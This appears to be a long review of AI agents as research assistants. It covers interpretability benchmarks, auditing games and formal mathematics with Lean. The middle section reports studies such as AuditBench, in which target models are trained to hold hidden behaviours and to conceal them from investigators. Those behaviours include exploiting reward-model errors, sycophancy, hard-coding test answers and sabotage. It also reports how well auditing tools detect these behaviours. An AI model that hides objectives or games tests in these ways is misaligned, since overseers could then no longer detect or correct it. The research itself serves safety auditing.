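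Gemini had the best scores for descriptions and tasks on the synthetic circuits, but the worst result here. It often treated an attention pattern or a logit lens reading as proof that a component caused the answer. HyVE's standard prompt may have encouraged this, since it states that every listed component is causally relevant. If the prompt used here had the same wording, it was misleading about the four traps. This is only one circuit with ten components, but the reversal is large enough that a high score on synthetic circuits is poor evidence of how an agent will do on a natural one.

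### One feature among 131,072

Unlike the tests so far, in which someone else had chosen the components, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find the right one themselves. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or weather forecasts, and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes texts, checks which features they activate, and submits the single feature it judges to best represent the concept.

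The benchmark compares this choice with a reference feature for each of its 20 tasks. Tan and colleagues call the reference "Expert", but no human experts attempted the tasks. Some reference features came from a public catalogue, and the researchers selected others with the help of texts they later used for scoring. That gives the reference an advantage in the tests based on those texts.

There are three scores:

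Ranking = 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 · AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T − T_control) / 4)

In the ranking score, r is the feature's average position when all features are sorted by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept, and r_ref is the same figure for the reference. AUROC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than an unrelated or deliberately confusing text does, with ties counting as half. For steering, GPT-4o rates how strongly the model's replies express the concept, from 0 to 4. T is the average rating with the feature added, and T_control is the higher of two average ratings, one with no steering and one with a random direction.

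| Agent | Ranking | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
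| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the reference on selectivity but reached only about half its steering score. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are weak at finding features with causal effects. However, the agents could only measure activations and could not steer the model before submitting, so the result is little evidence of how well they would use steering if they had it. It does show that a feature can respond to a concept without being able to make the model produce it. In one set of runs on Portuguese, seven of the ten agents chose features that had no measurable steering effect.

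The reference is not always the better choice. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.8, compared with 85.0 for the reference. The ranking score of the feature it found was only 4.0, because many other features responded more strongly to Portuguese text. On real estate listings, agents found features that steered more than twice as strongly as the reference, but a third to a half of the resulting text was broken or repetitive.

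Some failures occurred because agents misread their own results. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for Portuguese by writing the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that detects descriptions of symptoms. Its candidate scored 70.25 on a patient's history that mentioned no symptoms, which suggests that the feature responds to the style of medical notes, but GLM-5.2 dismissed the result as negligible.

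Agents could also reason well from the same kind of evidence. When Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, one candidate scored 32.92 on a sentence about a cat. Opus 5 then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the reference feature instead.

More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task and had the highest average score, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and came sixth. All three of an agent's attempts at a task ended with the same feature in only 20% to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent, so a single run is weak evidence that an agent has found the best feature.

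### From small circuits to large models

The synthetic circuits average about two components each, and each component has a clear role because someone wrote the program first. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee clear roles. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, for example, may have no single role, but an agent trained or tuned on circuits whose components all have clear roles could learn to assign it one anyway.

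There is a little evidence that a circuit's size itself makes it harder for agents to explain. On the LLaMA-7B circuit, the largest of the published ones, the agent's groups fell short of the experts' by 0.30 on the swap measure, and the next largest gap was 0.18. But this circuit also differs from the others in its task and in how doubtful its labels are, so size may not be the reason.

The models studied are all far smaller than the agents investigating them, and the agents always knew which circuit or concept to look for. In a frontier model, an agent would usually have to find the relevant components first, among many more candidates and with more backup components. Claude's success with the backup head in Llama-3-8B suggests that agents can handle some of these difficulties. None of the three studies tests whether agents can find the relevant components without a list of components or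 a target concept.

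## Does access to a model's internals help an agent uncover hidden behaviour?

An agent that checks a new model for unwanted behaviour usually doesn't know what the behaviour is or where to look. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains an unusual behaviour into a target model and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to identify it.

### A hidden behaviour with a known answer

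*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams of people could discover the hidden objective of a target model. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and a chat model can learn to exploit errors in those scores. The researchers taught the target about such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. The target then did whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. For example, it preferred recipes with chocolate. Four teams investigated the target without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three discovered its objective.

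The game has a ground truth because the researchers planted the behaviour, so they don't have to rely on expert labels, which are doubtful for some published circuits. Using agents as investigators also makes the game repeatable, whereas a human team knows the answer after playing once. Researchers can start any number of agents from the same state, with and without a given tool, and compare how often they succeed.

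The disadvantage is that a deliberately added behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually add the behaviour by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrow set of examples. This may leave obvious traces in the activations that a behaviour from ordinary training would not leave.

### Combining many weak investigations

In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an investigator agent that played the same game. The agent could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools and came to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed.

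A single run of the agent uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

Extra attempts alone would account for some of the improvement. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

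1 − 0.87ⁿ

The chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is 43%, almost exactly Anthropic's result. But the combining agent probably had more than four reports. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes on the study titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, says the agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. Ten runs would include a success 75% of the time. On these figures, when one of the reports contained the right answer, the combining agent chose it at most 56% of the time. An agent in a real audit would also need to recognise the correct report, and its choice would be much harder to check because nobody would have the answer.

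Combining audits helped more in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), where agents only had to score how likely it was that someone had fine-tuned a model to be harmful. At a threshold strict enough to flag no harmless models, combining audits raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless models, the rate rose only from 40.4% to 55.8%. Much of the gain at the strict threshold may therefore come from averaging out erratic scores.

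Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, were key to winning its game. Boyer interprets this to mean that the agent needed at least one of them. This evidence comes from a single target, which Anthropic had also used while developing the agent, so the agent may suit that target unusually well. Boyer also notes that on production models the agent found harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

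### Fifty-six targets

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 target models, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain settings. For example, one target subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users from Anthropic.

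Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of instilling it with two forms of training the target to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled the behaviour with either transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The weaker form of concealment training then had the target imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession, and the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. They found that, before concealment training, document-trained targets revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained targets on about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

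The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set the target's general instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them matches the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each target 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with chat plus one tool, for each of 12 tools, giving 11,648 runs in total.

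Seven of the tools are black-box, meaning that they don't require access to activations:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the target's answer.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion has the target continue plain text outside the chat format.
- Each of these three also has a scaffolded version, in which another model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent receives all the results.
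- Petri, a separate auditing agent, supplies transcripts of its own conversations with the target.

The five white-box tools read or change activations. They are SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language.

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
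| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools helped mainly with document-trained targets. On these, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Prompting these targets to continue documents probably brings out some of the material that taught them their behaviour. Gains on transcript-trained targets were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger concealment training.

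White-box tools depended even more on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | a difference of less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

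These averages combine tools with very different results. Even on the easiest targets, in the first row, steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone. The five tools together averaged 6.7 points better than chat alone on those targets, so the other four must have averaged about 11 points better. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens added little overall.

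SAEs did help the agent uncover one behaviour, scepticism about regulating AI. On one of the easiest targets, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, because features related to regulation and AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which had no access to activations. None of the white-box tools helped with the target that favours Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling exposed two versions of that target in 15 and 14 of 16 runs, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

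These success rates are generous because the agent needs only one correct guess out of ten, much like the Hit@k measure for code search. Every target also has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

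### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

One problem is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When a document-trained target had a behaviour that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Agents also used prefilling badly, often supplying an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

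Another cause is noise, which can distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on the target that defers to users who are wrong, but successes on the animal welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37. Steering targets towards honesty often made them admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads.

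Agents also saw relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Similarly, code search agents often read the right function but leave it out of their answer.

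Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with agents more capable than Haiku 4.5. Their main results don't test this, because every run used the same investigator.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Interpretability tools were key to Anthropic's result in 2025, but in AuditBench they performed much worse than the best black-box tools. The choice of targets probably explains part of the difference. According to Boyer, the 2025 target's behaviour came from synthetic documents. In AuditBench, white-box tools clearly helped only on document-trained targets with the weaker concealment training.

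The studies also compared the tools with different alternatives. AuditBench's agent could not search the target's training data, and its white-box tools were compared with scaffolded tools built for the benchmark. The investigations differed in length too. Boyer reports that each run in 2025 took three to eight hours, whereas AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens leaves little room to follow up a long list of features.

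Both results are consistent with the idea that access to internals helps when training has left a conspicuous trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* looks for that trace directly by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices before fine-tuning and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards, a standard method called singular value decomposition breaks the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

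W₁ − W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Keeping only the dominant part isolates the implanted behaviour if fine-tuning concentrated the behaviour in that part. On AuditBench, this method did substantially better than earlier ones on targets trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

A black-box alternative compares the two models' next-token scores and amplifies the differences, which exposes words that the target would almost never produce. It performed as well as the weight comparison, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt was used in place of the original model.

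AuditBench may be an unusually favourable test for methods that compare a model's weights with those of an earlier version. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the targets with low-rank adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. A behaviour that developed over the whole of training could be spread much more widely, and there might be no earlier version without it to compare against.

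### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. The causes of such behaviours are unknown, so the researchers scored predictions about experiments instead. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

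In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max` − 1 and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. The parameter names evidently caused the error, since only 1 of 30 responses misstated the range after the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

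The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a network trained to describe activations in words.

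The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims, here the chance that it rates a true claim above a false one.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when they varied the number of tool calls.

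The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a model judging the NLA's descriptions found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. The predictor had to guess the connection, and the descriptions sometimes misled it. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma entered the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The user had never mentioned the name. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else and answered correctly.

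The NLA helped in other cases. In one, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text, and the NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma had registered this limitation. With these descriptions, the predictor correctly became more confident that stressing the need for natural-language replies wouldn't change the recommendation.

Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviours are easier to detect because they introduce content that doesn't come from the prompt. If features about AI regulation are active when the prompt doesn't mention the subject, an agent has good reason to investigate. Natural behaviours more often result from something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

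A common argument is that interpretability tools are still useful for suggesting hypotheses. To test this, the researchers took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both of which predate the NLA's publication. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Agents in AuditBench had trouble finding the right hypothesis, but they aren't told which behaviour to explain, so they have many more possibilities to consider.

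The predictors could only read activations, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to the interventions that provided causal evidence in the circuit studies. The test also includes only behaviours whose causes can be revealed by editing the prompt, and an investigator can simply make that edit. Developers need internal evidence more when no edit would settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones, which have no known answers to check the tools against.

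## How does an agent explore mathematical objects?

An agent can compute the sum of the first n odd numbers for many values of n and guess a rule, but it needs a proof to show that the rule holds for every n. This problem is a small example of how an agent gets from computed cases to a proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts.

### Computing examples

An agent can begin with one line of Python:

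`[sum(2*i + 1 for i in range(n)) for n in range(1, 7)]`

The output is `[1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36]`, which suggests that the first n odd numbers add up to n². More cases would support the guess but would not prove it. For example, the formula n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 1000) also gives the right sum for the first 1,000 values of n, then fails at n = 1001.

Research questions usually involve objects that plain Python lacks, such as groups, knots or systems of polynomials. Computer algebra systems supply these. SageMath, a free one, gives Python programs access to many specialised packages, including GAP for group theory. An agent can also use a SAT solver to find a small object with some property, or to rule out such an object at a given size. The solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that none exist.

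*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) measured how much such tools help. It used 133 questions from the recent mathematical literature that seemed suited to computation and had a number or formula as the answer, so that software could compare each response with the published result. Fifteen systems answered each question once from reasoning alone and once as an agent, with up to 15 calls to SageMath and a documentation search.

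| System | Solved without tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% |

All fifteen systems improved, by 9.7 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for Kimi K2.7 to 27.8 for Qwen. GPT-5.5's gain of ten questions could be partly luck, but all fifteen systems are unlikely to have improved by luck. The cause of the improvement is less clear because, as Snopov and Magai point out, the agents also had documentation, a different prompt and several rounds in which to work. The agents used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens, so some might have done better simply by reasoning for longer.

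The average solve rate rose from 41% to 60% in combinatorics but by only 2.2 points in the analysis of partial differential equations. In group theory no system solved more than 44% of the questions, even though SageMath includes GAP, so having software for a subject doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it to answer research questions.

Agents tended either to finish within three or four rounds or to use all 15 calls. The strongest agents mostly finished early, which suggests they reasoned their way to an answer and then checked it with SageMath. Weaker agents tried to compute the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 used all 15 calls on 90 of the 133 questions.

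Many calls failed because the code was wrong. The agents' programs raised 2,547 errors, most often because the agent had treated one kind of SageMath object as another. Another 664 errors came from undefined names, typically because each call started a new session and the agent relied on a variable from an earlier one. A notebook, which Goodfire recommends for interpretability work, would avoid that problem. After a failed call, the next call worked 69% to 77% of the time for GPT-5.5 and four other systems, but only 16% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5, because it kept retrying variants of computations that were too large to finish.

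One of GPT-5.5's runs shows how computing examples can help. The question asked for formulas for two properties of a family of knots, the torsion order and the second torsion order. Two numbers, p and k, determine each knot in the family. SageMath has no command for either property, so the agent computed a polynomial associated with each knot for small values of p and looked at the gaps between the polynomial's exponents. The largest gap was always p − 1, which known theory allowed the agent to take as the torsion order. A further matrix calculation suggested that the second torsion order was (p − 2)/2, rounded down. Neither value changed when the agent varied k. Larger cases exceeded the time limit, so the agent submitted both formulas on this evidence. The benchmark scores only the final answer and doesn't require a proof. The formulas had already appeared in a 2024 paper, so the agent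 may have seen them in training.

### Searching over programs

In some problems, the goal is to find an object that is as large or as efficient as possible. An agent can search over programs that construct such objects. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, work this way. A language model writes a new version of a program, and an evaluator runs it and scores the resulting object. The system keeps the better programs, gives the model some of them as a basis for its next attempt, and repeats the process many times.

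The cap set problem, for which FunSearch found new lower bounds, shows how the score works. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of three in every position. The problem is to find the largest such collection. A fixed part of the program goes through all the possible vectors in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, and the score is the size of the resulting set. For n = 3, going through the vectors in dictionary order produces a set of 8. The largest possible set has 9, so a function that produces it would score one point more and be kept.

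The search compares too many programs for anyone to grade by hand. It also benefits from a score that rises gradually, because the model can build on a slightly better program. An attempted proof that Lean rejects gets no such score. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also observes that these systems work best when the objective is a computable number, and that they search a narrow space that people fix in advance. AlphaEvolve widened that space by revising whole codebases instead of a single function. Snopov and Magai list an improved method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices among AlphaEvolve's results.

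A search of this kind can prove that a mathematical object exists but can't rule one out. For example, a cap set of a given size proves that the maximum is at least that large, and anyone can check the set without understanding the program that built it. A larger set may still exist even if the search fails to find one.

General coding agents can now write and run such searches themselves. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) reports several graphs, including one with 134 points in which no 6 points are all joined to each other and no 8 are all unjoined. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the search code, while the author set objectives and suggested strategies. The agent found one of the paper's graphs less than two hours after the author first asked it to improve a bound. A Python program can verify each graph directly.

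### Proving a statement in Lean

To prove the guess about odd numbers, the agent first has to state it in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library, which contains over 267,000 theorems. `Finset.range n` is the set of numbers from 0 to n − 1, so the terms of the sum are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof.

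Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describe how a proof proceeds from there. Lean maintains a proof state, which lists the goals that remain and the hypotheses available for proving them. The agent changes this state with commands called tactics. The tactic `induction` replaces the theorem with two goals, one for n = 0 and one that goes from any number k to k + 1. In the second, the agent has the hypothesis

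`ih : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range k, (2 * i + 1) = k ^ 2`

and must prove

`∑ i ∈ Finset.range (k + 1), (2 * i + 1) = (k + 1) ^ 2`

Suppose it tries `rw [ih]`, which looks for the left side of `ih` in the goal and replaces it with the right side. Lean returns an error because the left side doesn't occur there. The sum in the goal runs one term further, to k + 1. The message shows both expressions, so the agent can see the mismatch. It then searches Mathlib for a theorem that separates the last term from a sum and finds `Finset.sum_range_succ`. The repaired proof is:

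```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The `simp` tactic simplifies the case n = 0 to a trivial equation. In the other case, the first rewrite splits off the last term so that the second can use the hypothesis. This leaves k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)², which `ring` proves by ordinary algebra.

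Tactics are programs and may contain mistakes, but those mistakes can't make a false statement pass. Tactics build a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and the kernel checks that proof at the end. An agent can therefore try any tactic, though a bad one can waste time.

### How an agent repairs a proof

In *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) built this cycle of errors and repairs into an agent system. They tested it on combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of letters. Mathlib doesn't cover the subject, so they wrote a Lean library of 93 definitions and lemmas for it.

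LAMP divides the work between two agents. The Planner describes a strategy in words and names the lemmas to use. The Builder turns the plan into tactics, and can look up the current goal, search Mathlib or consult a structured guide to the new library. Lean then checks the result, and the harness selects the next step.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The proof still contains `sorry` | The Builder tries again |
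| The proof uses a name that doesn't exist | The harness reloads the library's source code into the context, and the Builder tries again |
| Lean reports another error | The Builder receives the error and tries again |
| Three attempts have failed | The Planner receives a summary and proposes a new strategy |
| There are no errors and no `sorry` | The harness saves the proof |

Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder, so an unfinished proof compiles and the harness has to check for `sorry` separately. In the odd-number example, the failed rewrite would go back to the Builder because induction was the right strategy. LAMP allows three strategies with three attempts each.

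Running Kimi K2.6, LAMP proved 87 of 90 test theorems. The same model without the agent system proved 53, but some of that difference may come from LAMP's extra attempts. Two further tests are more informative because they kept LAMP's limit of nine attempts. LAMP proved 76 theorems without its search and lookup tools, and 77 when the Builder also had to do the planning. The tools mattered most for the 17 theorems that Srinivasan and Patawar had rated hard. LAMP proved 15 of these with the tools and 8 without them. These results come from single runs on a test set that the researchers wrote, and many of the theorems are basic lemmas, so the 96.7% success rate is weak evidence of how LAMP would perform on research problems.

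The error messages were less useful when the plan was wrong. LAMP failed 38 times in total with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of Kimi. In 29 of those cases, it had a plausible strategy but couldn't complete every step. Only seven failures came from invalid Lean code, all by DeepSeek.

One of the 90 theorems was false. Its name, `primitive_minimal_period_is_length`, suggests that it claimed a word which isn't a repetition of a shorter word has no period shorter than its own length. The word "aba" would be a counterexample, since its first and third letters match, which gives it a period of two. Kimi's Planner identified the theorem as false and declined to attempt it, while the other two models kept looking for a proof.

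### From an informal proof to a checked one

A research proof usually omits many steps that Lean requires, so searching for one directly in Lean is slow. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) uses one system, Rethlas, to find a proof in ordinary language and another, Archon, to translate it into Lean.

They tried the pair on a question that the mathematician D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. It concerns rings, which are collections of objects that one can add, subtract and multiply. An ideal is a part of a ring that stays closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring. A local ring has a single largest ideal m, and its powers m², m³ and so on form smaller and smaller ideals. Now take any sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … in a local ring of the standard type called Noetherian. The ring is quasi-complete if, for every such sequence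 and every k, some ideal Aₛ in the sequence satisfies

Aₛ ⊆ (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ∩ …) + mᵏ

It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for all sequences whose ideals have only zero in common. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

Rethlas, which ran on GPT-5.4, uses one agent to write a proof and another to check it. The checking agent sends back any errors until it finds none. The writing agent has instructions for common techniques, such as trying a simple example, looking for a counterexample or breaking the problem into parts. It can also search 13.6 million mathematical statements by meaning.

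Rethlas first recognised that it could answer Anderson's question with a no by finding a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that isn't weakly quasi-complete. It drafted three plans and made no clear progress on two of them. While working on these, it used the search to find the result it needed, a theorem by Jensen that characterises the rings that can arise as completions of a certain kind of ring with unique factorisation. Ju and colleagues say that someone without expertise in the area would have great difficulty finding this theorem. Rethlas applied it to the ring of power series in x, y and z in which x² = yz. In this ring, x·x and y·z are different factorisations of the same element. Jensen's theorem then provides a ring that is weakly quasi-complete but has a quotient that isn't, so the answer to Anderson's question is no. Rethlas took about 45 minutes.

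Archon took about 80 hours to translate the proof into Lean. One of its agents writes the code, with `sorry` at every step it hasn't yet proved, and another plans the next task in a fresh context. Archon has a separate planner because an agent with a long record of its own failures in context gave up more readily. A third agent compares recent sessions to detect when the work has stalled.

During the translation, Archon discovered that its first construction of the ring relied on an assumption about countability that the standard axioms of mathematics don't justify, and it rebuilt the construction over several sessions. The published proof of one key lemma used a theory that is missing from Mathlib, so Archon found a different proof. The finished project has 19,448 lines.

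People downloaded paywalled papers but made no mathematical decisions during the run. They reviewed a simplified version of the final statement, and a separate program confirmed that the formal theorem matched it and used only Lean's standard axioms. Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert writing 150 to 250 lines of code a day would have needed several months. They describe Archon's code as verbose, so an expert's version might be much shorter.

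Rethlas's own checker is less reliable than Lean. In a separate problem about algebraic groups, the checker accepted a proof that cited a theorem from a survey article, although the theorem as stated there didn't include the claim the proof needed. Liu, a co-author of the Rethlas paper, explains that the agent had to quote every cited result in full, and the right source was a copyrighted book, so the agent cited the survey instead.

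Liu also writes that Rethlas struggles with larger problems because it pursues one hypothesis at a time and rereads its whole draft in every round. Its successor, Danus, runs several Rethlas provers in parallel and stores each accepted statement in a shared graph, so a prover can load only the ones it needs. On one problem in combinatorics, three Rethlas runs produced no proof that passed the checker, while Danus solved it in about five days. Its graph contained 3,157 accepted statements, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. A language model, rather than Lean, checked these statements, and Liu reports that it occasionally accepted false ones.

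### From small cases to a theorem

Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University combined these methods to answer a question in Ramsey theory that had been open since the early 1980s. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage, including what the researchers did themselves.

A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges. For given numbers s and t, the researchers consider graphs in which no s points are all joined to each other and no t points are all unjoined from each other. Such a graph is doubly saturated if adding any edge creates a group of s joined points and removing any edge creates a group of t unjoined ones. The pentagon is an example for s = t = 3. It has no triangle and no three unjoined points, but adding a diagonal creates a triangle and removing a side leaves three points unjoined. In 1982, Grinstead and Roberts reported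 three other examples and asked whether there were more.

For s = t = 4, an existing catalogue of graphs contained six examples. For s = 4 and t = 5, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ candidate graphs, too many to list, so the researchers used a SAT solver. They represented each possible edge by a variable that is true if the edge is present. To rule out four mutually joined points, they required at least one of the six possible edges among every four points to be absent. They added further conditions to express double saturation.

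The solver showed that no such graph has 18 points or fewer. It ran for a day on 19 points without finishing. Some of the smaller examples were circulant, meaning the points lie on a circle and two points are joined if the distance between them is on a fixed list. The researchers guessed that this graph would be circulant too, and with that restriction the solver found one with distances 4, 5, 6 and 8.

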